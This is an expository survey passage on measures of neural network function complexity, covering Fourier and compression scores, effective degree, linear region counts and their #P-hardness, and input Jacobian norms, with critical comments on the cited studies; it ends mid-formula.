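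The difference comes from the rescaling property of ReLU described in the first section. With ReLU, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number c has the same effect as dividing its biases by c and multiplying its output by c. The scores do not depend on the size of the output, and smaller biases do not make the function oscillate more. Without biases, a ReLU network is linear along every ray from the origin. In contrast, sin(cz) oscillates c times as fast as sin(z), and tanh(cz) approaches a step function as c grows, and these effects compound with each extra layer.

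Other parts of the architecture also matter:

| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| Width, size of biases | None |
| Layer normalization (rescales a layer's values to mean 0 and variance 1) | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections (add a layer's input to its output) | Keep complexity very low at any depth, with every activation |
| Gating (multiplies one set of values by another) | Raises complexity, even with ReLU |

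An extreme case is a network whose parameters are the magnitudes and phases of the waves that make up its output. Random parameters favour no frequency, so the resulting functions look like white noise. After training on 40% of a photograph's pixels, the network reproduced those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the others looked random.

Teney and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias comes from particular components, above all ReLU, and is not a general property of neural networks. Researchers may have settled on those components because they suit real data. The evidence that the bias comes from the components is strong, since swapping one changes the result and gradient descent plays no role. For tanh, sine and Gaussian units, though, the preferred complexity depends on the weight distribution as well as the architecture. Mingard and colleagues used this dependence to weaken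 the bias of tanh networks on seven-bit inputs.

The three scores rose and fell together across these networks, but Teney and colleagues show this in scatter plots and give no correlation coefficients. They also point out that different activation functions produce visibly different patterns that the scores do not capture.

One experiment tested whether the findings extend to language models by generating sequences of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with random weights. The sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing the usual GELU units with ReLU made them more compressible, while tanh and sine units made them less so. The network generated each sequence by repeatedly picking its most likely next token. Text generated this way can easily fall into loops, so the result is only indirect evidence about the function from context to next token.

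### From random weights to trained networks

A preference at random weights matters for generalization only if it persists through training. Teney and colleagues tested this with lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The label depends on whether the remainder of the list's sum after division by M is at most M/2, so it switches more often when M is smaller. ReLU networks could fit the training data for M = 10, 7 and 4, but they generalized only for M = 10. Some networks with other activations generalized in all three cases once Teney and colleagues tuned a constant that multiplies the input to every unit. The best constant was larger when the label switched more often. Some activations failed whatever the constant, so the right level of complexity is not enough for generalization.

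Teney and colleagues trained networks to map the coordinates of each pixel in a photograph to its brightness, and the networks' Fourier complexity rose as they fitted the details. They then shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The ReLU networks returned to low complexity, while tanh, sine and Gaussian networks kept some of the added complexity. A ReLU network therefore seems to need a precise arrangement of weights to represent a complex function, which gradient descent can find but random sampling almost never does.

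### A search for better activations

If ReLU favours simple functions, it may be a poor choice for complicated targets. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, search for an activation function suited to each task. They represent the activation as straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a fresh network with the activation fixed, and an outer loop then adjusts the activation to reduce the error on held-out data. Complexity is not part of the search objective, so any change in it is a finding and not something the search was designed to produce.

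They measured complexity by total variation, which adds up the absolute changes in output along a line between two training points:

$$TV = \sum_i |f(x_{i+1}) - f(x_i)|.$$

On four standard image classification datasets, the search improved little on ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it arrived at a curve much like GELU. But when the same networks had to predict the class as a number, such as 7 for a handwritten seven, the best learned activations clearly beat ReLU, and more complex networks were more accurate. On 16 tabular datasets, the best level of complexity varied by dataset. On 22 arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks, a single activation learned on all of them together reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

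These results are good evidence that a bias towards simplicity can hurt, but total variation is a crude measure of that bias because it depends on the size of a function's outputs as well as how much they oscillate. For example, the straight line 4x and the full wave sin(2πx) both have a total variation of 4 between 0 and 1. The problem is smaller in regression than in classification, because regression targets fix the size of the network's outputs.

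### Effective degree

Zhang and colleagues, whose score the first section used to illustrate resolution, also work along lines between data points, but they fit polynomials to the outputs. Their effective degree takes five steps:

1. Pick two data points x₁ and x₂ at random.
2. Evaluate the network at blends αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, with α between 0 and 1. The sample points cluster near the two ends, which makes the fit more stable.
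3. Fit a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, Σ c_k T_k(2α − 1), to each output by least squares.
4. Compute the raw score, Σ k|c_k|, or the normalised score, which divides this by Σ |c_k|.
5. Average over the outputs and over many pairs of data points.

If the output along a line is α², its Chebyshev form is 3/8 + (1/2)T₁ + (1/8)T₂, so its raw score is 1/2 + 2/8 = 0.75. The coefficients sum to 1, so the normalised score is also 0.75. An output of α has a score of 0.5 in both versions. Doubling α² doubles its raw score to 1.5, and adding 1 to α² halves its normalised score to 0.375. Neither change makes the function more or less curved in any interesting sense.

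A polynomial restricted to a line almost always keeps its ordinary degree, even though the line covers only a small part of the domain. For instance, x₁x₂ has degree 2, and if α is the position along a line with direction (v₁, v₂), the coefficient of α² is v₁v₂, which is zero only if the line is parallel to an axis. Zhang and colleagues prove the result for polynomials in general when the data have a smooth distribution. They do not use the ordinary degree as their score, because a negligible high-order term can change it.

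Networks trained on polynomial targets of degree 1, 2 and 5 had raw scores of 0.72, 1.17 and 2.92, which increased with degree as expected. With doubled outputs, the scores were 1.34, 2.33 and 5.30, so the doubled linear target scored higher than the original quadratic one. The normalised score barely changed with doubling, which makes it safer for comparing networks with outputs of different sizes.

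The main evidence for effective degree is its correlation with the generalization gap. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network with residual connections, and ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-10. They trained each in 27 configurations, combining three batch sizes, three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They also measured effective degree in existing versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after further training on ImageNet. The comparison measures were weight norm and sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights move a small distance.

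| Models | Effective degree | Sharpness | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.94 | −0.47 |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.83 | −0.92 |
| CLIP, ImageNet, with mixup | 0.85 | −0.72 | −0.32 |
| CLIP, ImageNet, without mixup | 0.71 | −0.73 | weak |

Effective degree is the only measure whose correlation with the generalization gap is clearly positive in every row, as a complexity measure's should be if simpler functions generalize better. But weight norm has a negative correlation that is almost as strong for ViT-Tiny, and sharpness has one that is slightly stronger for CLIP without mixup. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images with blended labels. These blends lie on the lines along which effective degree is measured, so Zhang and colleagues analyse the CLIP models trained with and without mixup separately.

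There are two reasons to be cautious about the 0.99 correlation. Zhang and colleagues report whichever version of each measure correlates best, choosing between raw and normalised effective degree and among several distances for sharpness. The learning rates also differ by a factor of 100, so much of the correlation could come from differences between the three learning-rate groups. Computing the correlation within each learning rate would test this. For sharpness, the correlation can depend heavily on the choice of models and definition. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), rank correlations for another set of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 range from −0.50 to 0.28 depending on the definition.

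Intervening on effective degree tests its effect on accuracy more directly than correlations do. When Zhang and colleagues added it to the loss as a penalty, the accuracy of ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.8% to 90.8%, compared with 88.8% for mixup. The penalty did not help when the simplest pattern was the wrong one to learn. They showed this by joining images of handwritten digits to images of cars and trucks, so that either half predicted the label. When the digits were made random, accuracy fell from over 99% to about 48%, with or without the penalty.

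### High-order derivatives and image frequencies

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, object to measures based on how much the output changes. A large change can come from a steep but simple function or from a wiggly one, as with 4x and sin(2πx). For functions of one variable they propose

$$\text{Complexity}(f) = d \cdot \frac{M_d}{M_0 + M_1 + \dots + M_d},$$

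where M_k is the size of the k-th derivative and d is the highest order of derivative. If M_k is the largest absolute value between −1 and 1, then x scores 1/2 and x² scores 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. Multiplying either function by 10 changes nothing.

The definition works for polynomials but not for many other functions. A sine wave has nonzero derivatives of every order, so it has no highest one. A ReLU network consists of straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, and d is at most 1 however many pieces there are.

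Chang and colleagues cannot directly access the derivatives for large vision models, so they replace this score with one based on the frequencies within an image, where low frequencies are broad shapes and high frequencies are fine detail. They gradually replace one frequency band of an image with the same band of another image and measure the network's sensitivity, which is how much its output changes per unit of change in the image. Their score is the sensitivity to low frequencies divided by the sensitivity to high ones, and they read a larger ratio as a stronger simplicity bias.

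One study measured the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity in CLIP models after further training on CIFAR-10. Replacing ReLU with progressively smoother activations in a 50-layer ResNet raised the ratio from 1.59 to 2.42. Sensitivity to low frequencies barely changed, while sensitivity to high frequencies fell from 2.06 to 1.33. A score based on total variation stayed almost constant. In a 101-layer ResNet, the ratio rose less regularly, from 0.57 to 1.34. Vision transformers had higher ratios than either ResNet.

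The best amount of smoothing depended on the task. For the 50-layer ResNet, strong smoothing raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newly collected versions of it from 90.7% to 92.1%. Milder smoothing worked better on photographs from wildlife cameras. Smoothing also made the network easier to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the image. Under one standard attack, accuracy fell from 41% to 27%. That attack uses the network's gradients, which smoothing also alters, so the fall may not be due to the network's simplicity.

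The ratio is a questionable substitute for the derivative-based definition because the frequency of an image is different from the frequency of a function, and the supplement to *Neural Redshift* warns against confusing the two. A linear function that responds only to fine texture would have a very low ratio but be as simple as any other linear function. Chang and colleagues have shown that smoother activations make CLIP models rely less on fine detail, but this alone does not show that those models compute simpler functions.

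### Inputs that grids and lines miss

Teney and colleagues computed their Fourier and polynomial scores only for networks with two inputs, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A grid with 64 points per side needs 4,096 evaluations for two inputs and more than a billion for five, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. Extending the results to image models assumes that the same components have similar effects in those models.

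Measuring a function along lines is feasible in any number of dimensions, but most points on those lines are not realistic inputs. In one experiment with digit images, Teney and colleagues used lines between random corners of the input space, where every pixel takes its lowest or highest value. Lines between data points stay closer to real images, but a half-and-half blend of two unrelated photographs looks like a double exposure and has about half their pixel variance. Measurements along such lines also give little information about small changes to an image in other directions, including the ones attackers exploit.

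Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of lines matters by replacing the real images at both ends of each line with random noise. For ResNet18, the correlation between effective degree and the generalization gap fell only from 0.99 to 0.92. But training ViT-Tiny with the noise version as a penalty gave 87.3% accuracy, slightly below the 87.8% without a penalty. A score can therefore correlate strongly with generalization across a set of networks even when lowering it does not improve generalization.

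## Counting the linear regions of ReLU networks

A score computed from sample points can miss what a function does between them. With ReLU networks, one can avoid this problem because the function is made of flat pieces, and one can calculate exactly where each piece ends along a line. The number of these pieces, or linear regions, is a natural but imperfect measure of complexity. A network needs many regions to follow a complicated curve, but a function with many regions can also be close to a straight line.

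### Breakpoints and the sawtooth

A ReLU unit with a single input x computes ReLU(wx + b), which is zero on one side of the point x = −b/w and a sloping line on the other. Each unit in the first layer therefore cuts the input line at one point. Three units are enough to make a tooth:

$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

The units switch on at 0, 1/2 and 1, so the slope changes from 0 to 2, then to −2, then back to 0. The function has three breakpoints and four linear regions, and its graph is flat apart from one triangular peak of height 1.

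A second copy of the same layer can take T(x) as its input. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the second copy produces a complete tooth. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) covers the same range backwards, so the second copy produces another tooth. A third copy gives four teeth, and each further copy doubles the number. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes a sawtooth construction by Matus Telgarsky that produces 2ⁿ teeth from 3n + 4 neurons. With n = 10, that is 1,024 teeth from 34 neurons. A single hidden layer of 34 neurons could produce at most 35 pieces.

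Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, prove an upper limit for any ReLU network along a line. On a piece where all the earlier layers are linear, the total that a neuron receives is a straight line, which crosses zero at most once. A layer of n neurons can therefore cut each existing piece into at most n + 1 smaller ones. For L layers with n₁ to n_L neurons, this gives at most

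$$(n_1 + 1)(n_2 + 1)\cdots(n_L + 1)$$

pieces, a number that can grow exponentially with depth.

However, the number of pieces in the sawtooth fell sharply when Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the network's weights and biases. A later layer can split the side of a tooth only if that side crosses one of the layer's thresholds, and noise can leave many sides entirely above or below them.

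### Six definitions of a region

With one input, the number of regions is simply the number of breakpoints plus one. With more inputs, the count depends on what one means by a region. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in common use that are not equivalent. One of their examples is a network with six hidden neurons that computes

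$$f(x, y) = \max(-y,\ \min(0, -x)).$$

This function equals 0 where x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0, −x where x > 0 and y ≥ x, and −y everywhere else. The region where it equals −y spans 225° around the origin, so that region is not convex.

| What counts as one region | Regions in the example |
|---|---|
| All inputs that share one affine function | 3 |
| A connected piece with one affine function | 3 |
| A convex piece with one affine function | 4 |
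| A pattern of active and inactive neurons that occurs over an area | 5 |
| Any pattern of active and inactive neurons, even if it occurs only on a line | 7 |

The second row covers two of the six definitions. These two differ in whether a region includes its border. If it does, two separate areas with the same affine function can count as one region when a thin line joins them. In another example, the first row's definition gives 7 regions, while the two connected definitions give 8 and 9.

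The quantities in the first three rows depend only on the function, whereas those in the last two also depend on how the network computes it. For example, adding two identical neurons to a hidden layer and giving them output weights of +1 and −1 can add activation patterns without changing the function, because the neurons' contributions cancel. Hanin and Rolnick note that exact cancellation has probability zero when the weights are random. In a random network, a neuron that switches on or off therefore changes the slope of the output, unless inactive neurons in later layers block its signal.

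### The difficulty of exact counting

Stargalla and colleagues also show that counting regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for a network with one hidden layer. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. However, an efficient algorithm can check whether such a network has more than one region.

For networks with two hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-complete under the four definitions that depend only on the function. The proof turns a logical formula with n true-or-false variables into a network with n inputs. The network outputs zero everywhere except close to the combinations of 0s and 1s that satisfy the formula, so it has more than one region exactly when the formula has a solution. No known algorithm can efficiently decide that for every formula.

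A network with a third hidden layer can give each solution exactly 2ⁿ regions of its own, so a formula with k solutions produces 1 + k·2ⁿ connected regions. An algorithm that estimated this count to within a factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1 could tell whether a formula has any solutions. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can do this. For 20 inputs, the factor is about a million.

These results concern the worst case, and counting may be easier for an ordinary trained network than for one built from a logical formula. Even so, researchers usually count regions only along a line, in a plane or inside a small box. To count exactly along a line, they start with the whole segment, calculate where each first-layer neuron crosses zero, cut the segment at those points, and repeat this on each piece for each later layer.

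### Random networks and digit classifiers

Hanin and Rolnick asked how many regions a typical network has, rather than the largest possible number. They proved that, for networks with random weights and biases, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the segment's length times the number of neurons, and does not grow exponentially with depth.

Each neuron adds a breakpoint only where the weighted sum of its inputs crosses its threshold. Under the usual random initializations of the weights, this sum changes at a moderate rate as the network's input moves, whichever layer the neuron is in, so it can't swing across a wide range many times over a bounded segment. If the biases are also spread out, the sum crosses a typical threshold only a few times, and each neuron adds a roughly constant number of breakpoints on average. This limit doesn't apply to the sawtooth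 because its slopes double with every layer, which lets the sums in later layers cross their thresholds exponentially often.

Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, calculate that in very wide networks with one input and one output, each neuron contributes one breakpoint on average over the whole input line. A first-layer neuron has its single breakpoint at −b/w. For later layers, they find the chance that the value a neuron passes to its ReLU changes sign between two nearby inputs, and add up these chances along the line. The sum is 1 per neuron in every layer, although the breakpoints of later layers spread over a wider range. By this formula, three layers of 64 neurons would give about 193 pieces, while the upper limit is 65³, or 274,625.

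Hanin and Rolnick found that training on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changed the number of regions little. They trained fully connected networks of several sizes, which reached test accuracies of 95–98%, and counted regions along lines from the origin through random training images. All the networks started with about one region per neuron. The count fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its initial value over 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary first rose and then fell. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that networks may learn general patterns first, while regions expand, and then fit individual examples with smaller regions, but they call this speculation.

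Depth greatly increases the largest possible number of pieces, but a typical random deep network has about as many pieces along a line as a shallow one with the same number of neurons. This undermines the claim that depth makes typical functions complex. It also agrees with the low scores on frequency and compression measures that Teney and colleagues found for random ReLU networks of every depth they tried. Networks that are very deep compared with their width may be an exception, because the constant in Hanin and Rolnick's upper bound grows as layers get narrower or more numerous.

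A network with few regions along a line can still have many overall. In a plane, the count should grow roughly as the square of the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick counted about 4 × 10⁴ regions in a square containing three digit images, for a trained network with three layers of 64 neurons, which is about the square of its 192 neurons. The full input space has 784 dimensions, so the total could be far larger. The count's stability during training was also observed on only one easy task, which may not require many more regions than a random network already has.

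### More regions, less deviation from a straight line

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested whether the number of regions reflects how nonlinear a trained network is. For comparison they used absolute deviation, which is the area between the network's output along a path and the straight line joining the outputs at its two ends:

$$D(f) = \int |f(x) - a(x)|\,dx,$$

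where a(x) is the straight line. For a network with several outputs, they compute this for each output and take the length of the resulting vector.

Unlike total variation, absolute deviation separates the straight line 4x from the wave sin(2πx). Between 0 and 1, the line has a deviation of 0 and the wave about 0.64. It also gives little weight to tiny wiggles. Over the same interval, a single tooth of height 1 has two pieces and a deviation of 0.5, while a row of 500 teeth of height 0.001 has 1,000 pieces and a deviation of 0.0005. But like total variation, absolute deviation grows with the size of a network's outputs.

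The main experiment used ResNet18 networks of increasing width, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels made wrong. Gamba and colleagues measured regions and deviation along closed paths, each linking a training image to slightly shifted copies of itself. They found three stages as width increased:

| Base width (64 is standard) | Training error | Test error | Number of regions | Absolute deviation |
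|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | Above 30% | Falls | Rises | Low |
| 4 to 16 | Falls to zero | Rises to its peak | Rises | Rises to its peak |
| Above 16 | Zero | Falls again | Rises | Falls |

This rise and second fall in test error is called double descent. Absolute deviation closely followed the test error once the networks were wide enough to fit every label, whereas the number of regions increased throughout. The widest network would be the most complex by region count, even though it generalized better than the width-16 network and its output was closer to a straight line along these paths.

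Gamba and colleagues explain this by saying that neighbouring regions can have almost the same affine function. A wider network has more neurons and so more boundaries, but crossing a boundary may change the output's slope very little. The region count weights every boundary equally, however small the change in slope.

This explanation is plausible, but low deviation does not prove it. The sides of the 500 tiny teeth have slopes of +1 and −1, so neighbouring pieces differ considerably even though the curve stays close to a straight line. A more direct test would compare the slopes on the two sides of each boundary.

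Further results show that the region count is unreliable. Gamba and colleagues trained a ResNet18 and an eight-layer convolutional network called VGG8 with increasing fractions of wrong labels. Fitting wrong labels should require a more nonlinear function. Compared with clean labels, any amount of noise raised absolute deviation on at least 99% of paths for both networks. It also raised the number of regions on 78–100% of paths for ResNet18, but on almost none for VGG8. Within each trained network, the rank correlation between region count and absolute deviation across paths ranged from −0.15 to 0.27.

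### Local complexity, pattern entropy and boundary pieces

One way to improve the count is to consider only the regions near the data. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, add a little random noise to every bias and calculate how densely region boundaries fall around each data point on average. Their local complexity is the mean of this density over the data:

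$$LC \approx \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \nabla z_i(x) \rVert\; \rho_i(z_i(x))\; g_i(x)\,\right].$$

Here z_i(x) is the total that neuron i receives before its bias, and ∇z_i(x) is its gradient with respect to the input x. The term ρ_i(z_i(x)) is the probability density of the neuron's noisy threshold at z_i(x), and g_i(x) is 1 if the neuron's signal can reach the output and 0 otherwise. A neuron therefore adds most to the score if many data points lie near its threshold and its total changes quickly there.

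Local complexity is practical for larger networks because one can estimate it from gradients at sampled data points without listing any regions. It is also less sensitive to fragile arrangements of weights. Patel and Montúfar prove that local complexity gives an upper bound on a form of total variation over the data, so a network with low enough local complexity cannot vary much there. They also reproduce an earlier finding that the number of regions near the training data drops late in training.

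The bound works in only one direction, however. A network can have high local complexity and still vary little, because the formula ignores how much a neuron's switching changes the output. A neuron with a tiny output weight counts as much as one with a large output weight. The score can also change under the weight rescaling described in the first section, even though the function stays the same. If a neuron's incoming weights and bias grow tenfold and the noise stays the same size, the noise moves the boundary only a tenth as far, which changes the density at nearby data points.

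Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, weight activation patterns by how often the data produce them. Their measure for a layer is the entropy of its patterns,

$$H = -\sum_z p(z) \log_2 p(z),$$

where p(z) is the fraction of inputs that produce the pattern z. Four equally common patterns give 2 bits. If one pattern accounts for 97% of the inputs and three others for 1% each, the entropy is only about 0.24 bits. Rare patterns thus matter much less than in a plain count, but two common patterns still count as different even if the network treats them almost identically.

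For classifiers, *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) proposes instead counting the affine pieces of the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the predicted class changes. This count ignores changes of slope within a class, which don't affect the predicted label. The exclusive-or network from the first section has three linear regions. With a cut-off of 0.5, its decision boundary consists of two straight lines, x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, so the boundary count is 2.

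The paper acknowledges that this count may be too simple, because it ignores the lengths of the pieces and how they are arranged. The count can therefore have the same problem as the region count. A boundary made of a thousand almost parallel pieces may be nearly straight, but it has a higher count than one with ten sharp corners.

### Self-supervised networks and random labels

Two studies from 2026 use region counts to compare training methods and tasks of different difficulty. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) studies self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels, by counting regions in a plane through three images from different classes. The training methods it covers make the network's representations of two altered copies of an image similar, and some also push the representations of different images apart.

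| Training method | MNIST regions | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (uses labels) | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| Triplet loss (uses labels) | 7,365 | 85.3% | 41,413 | 82.0% |
| SimCLR (self-supervised) | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| MoCo (self-supervised) | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimSiam (self-supervised) | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |
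| BYOL (self-supervised) | 3,730 | 67.7% | 20,946 | 76.4% |

Muthivhi and van Zyl found that self-supervised networks mostly had fewer linear regions than networks trained with labels. They suggest that training a network to represent two copies of an image similarly encourages the copies to share activation patterns, which merges regions. They conclude that self-supervised networks need far fewer regions for comparable accuracy, but every self-supervised method was less accurate than every method that used labels. The count also did not predict accuracy among the self-supervised methods. On MNIST, SimSiam and BYOL had almost the same number of regions, but their accuracies differed by more than 11 percentage points.

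Qi and colleagues measured how the number of linear regions changes as a task gets harder. They trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on random points in a square, each with a random label, and made the task harder by adding points. They counted every region in the square exactly and averaged the counts over five runs.

| Training points | Regions before training | Regions after 50,000 epochs |
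|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 |

The number of regions rose as the number of points increased from 200 to 500, as expected if fitting more random labels requires a more complex function. Beyond 500 points it fell, and with 10,000 points the network had almost no regions left and failed to form a useful decision boundary. Qi and colleagues call this fall "expressivity saturation". In three dimensions, networks of the same size also ended with fewer regions when they had more points to fit, but the drop was much smaller over the 100 epochs tested.

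A low count here is a sign that the network failed to fit the data. The network has just over 2,200 weights and biases, so it probably cannot memorise 10,000 random labels. If it cannot, predicting equal odds everywhere is close to the best it can do, and a nearly flat function with few regions does that. How far the count falls also depends on the optimizer. After 10,000 epochs on 5,000 points, the network had 452 regions with Adam, the usual optimizer, and 962 with SGD.

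Adding regions on purpose can help. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (Wei, Qi and Shen, 2026) describes a method that penalises large total inputs to neurons early in training, which tends to move the neurons' thresholds closer to the data and create more regions there. This improved performance on toy datasets. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy early in training, and final accuracy was about the same or slightly higher.

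### Capacity, partition and function

Region counts give their firmest results about capacity. If a target has Q linear pieces along some line, the upper limit on pieces means that a ReLU network with L hidden layers needs at least

$$N \ge L\,(Q^{1/L} - 1)$$

neurons to match it exactly. This says nothing about whether training will find the right weights. For a target with 16 pieces and a network with three hidden layers, the formula requires at least 5 neurons. When Qi and colleagues trained such networks, the smallest that reliably came within 0.02 of the target everywhere had 144. For targets with 24 or 32 pieces, none of their networks succeeded, even with 192 neurons.

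A count of activation patterns in a trained network describes how its neurons divide up the input space. It can show that boundaries have moved towards or away from the data. To conclude that the learned function has become simpler or more complex, one also needs to know how much the output changes across those boundaries.

Kogan and colleagues define a count that comes closer to measuring the function itself. For a function of one input, they take the smallest number of pieces in any continuous piecewise linear function that stays within a chosen tolerance of it. They intended the count for target functions, but it would work equally well for learned ones. With a tolerance of 0.001, the row of 500 tiny teeth needs one piece and the single tooth of height 1 needs two, so the single tooth now has the higher count, whereas it had the lower one under the plain count. The result depends on the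 tolerance, so one would have to state the tolerance and choose it relative to the size of the outputs. One could also apply the count along lines through a high-dimensional input space. Extending it to the whole space would be much harder, because a tolerance of zero gives the ordinary region count.

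## Input Jacobian norms of trained image classifiers

The input Jacobian measures how steeply a network's output changes, which a count of linear regions leaves out. It is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, so its entry J_ij is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. Researchers usually reduce the matrix to its Frobenius norm:

$$\lVert J(x) \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}(x)^2}.$$

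If one adds independent Gaussian noise with a small variance ε to each input coordinate, the expected squared change in the output is about ε times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. The norm therefore describes the average response to small random changes. The response to the worst possible change of the same size can be much larger.

### A two-input example

An image classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The exclusive-or network from the first section becomes a classifier if its output g serves as the logit for "the bits differ" and 1 − g as the logit for "the bits match".

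At the point (0.4, 0.5), g equals x₁ + x₂, or 0.9. The rows of the logit Jacobian are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so its norm is 2. After the softmax, the probability p of "differ" is about 0.69. The norm of the probability Jacobian is 4p(1 − p), or about 0.86.

Multiplying both logits by 10 changes no classification, but it raises the logit norm from 2 to 20 and lowers the probability norm from 0.86 to about 0.013. The probability norm falls because the softmax has saturated, meaning p is so close to 1 that small changes to the logits hardly affect it.

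Both norms also depend on the scale of the inputs. Rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 and multiplying the first-layer weights by 255 to compensate leaves every prediction the same but makes both norms 255 times larger. Comparisons between networks therefore need a common input scale.

### Thousands of fully connected networks

The best-known study of the norm is by Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. They averaged the norm of the probability Jacobian over the test images, which requires no labels. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They varied the width from 1 to 65,536 and the depth from 2 to 65, and used five activation functions, five optimizers, and various learning rates, batch sizes and initial weight sizes.

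The main comparison on CIFAR-10 included only the 2,160 networks that fitted every training image, so that differences between them could not be due to a failure to fit. Networks with larger input Jacobian norms tended to have larger generalization gaps. A smaller experiment gave the same result on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting. Four changes reduced both the generalization gap and the norm:

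- using true labels instead of random ones
- adding shifted and flipped copies of the training images
- using ReLU instead of an activation that levels off at 0 and 1
- training on small batches instead of the whole training set at once

Their second measure counts transitions, which occur when a hidden unit switches from one linear piece to another. They shifted a test image sideways in small steps until it returned to its starting position, and counted the transitions along the way. In the paired comparisons, the transition count and the generalization gap changed in the same direction, except when they changed the batch size and optimizer. Like the region counts of Gamba and colleagues, the transition count did not generally track the gap across networks of different sizes, because it grows with the number of units.

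Both measures varied strongly across the input space. The researchers trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and tracked the measures along ellipses passing through three training digits. The norm and the density of transitions dropped sharply near each digit, and were higher between digits of different classes than between digits of the same class. On random ellipses, far from any data, the norm stayed uniform. Softmax saturation could explain some of the norm's drop near the digits, since a network is usually most confident about images it has fitted, but it cannot explain the drop in transitions, which depend only on the hidden units.

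### Before or after the softmax

Novak and colleagues report that the logit Jacobian predicted test performance less well than the probability Jacobian, and their analysis suggests a reason. If the logits are about equally steep everywhere, the gradient of p, the probability that the network gives to an image's true class, has a norm roughly proportional to p(1 − p). This is close to zero when the network is either confidently right or confidently wrong. In their plots, the images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

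The average norm therefore partly measures how often a network makes low-confidence predictions on test images. A network that generalizes well probably makes fewer of them, which could produce some of the correlation between the norm and the generalization gap even if the network's function is no simpler.

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, came to the opposite conclusion about the softmax. Their measure, output sensitivity, is the variance of the change in a network's output when one adds random noise to its input. They correlated four measures with test loss for VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10:

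| Measure | Before softmax | After softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Output sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.38 |

The two studies used different architectures and predicted different quantities. Novak and colleagues predicted a gap in accuracy, which does not change when all the logits are rescaled. Forouzesh and colleagues predicted test loss, and they point out that dividing the outputs by a constant lowers both the loss and the sensitivity. Some of the 0.65 correlation may therefore come from differences in output scale.

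The reported correlation of 0.38 is hard to interpret. The paper's formula averages the output change over all classes before taking the variance. Because probabilities always sum to 1, their changes average to exactly zero, so every network should have the same score. The correlation must come from a different calculation or from rounding error.

### Predicting test loss before training

Forouzesh and colleagues also claim that output sensitivity can predict test loss before training. For a fully connected ReLU network with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, they derive

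$$S = \frac{D}{K}\left(\frac{H}{2}\right)^{M} \sigma^2,$$

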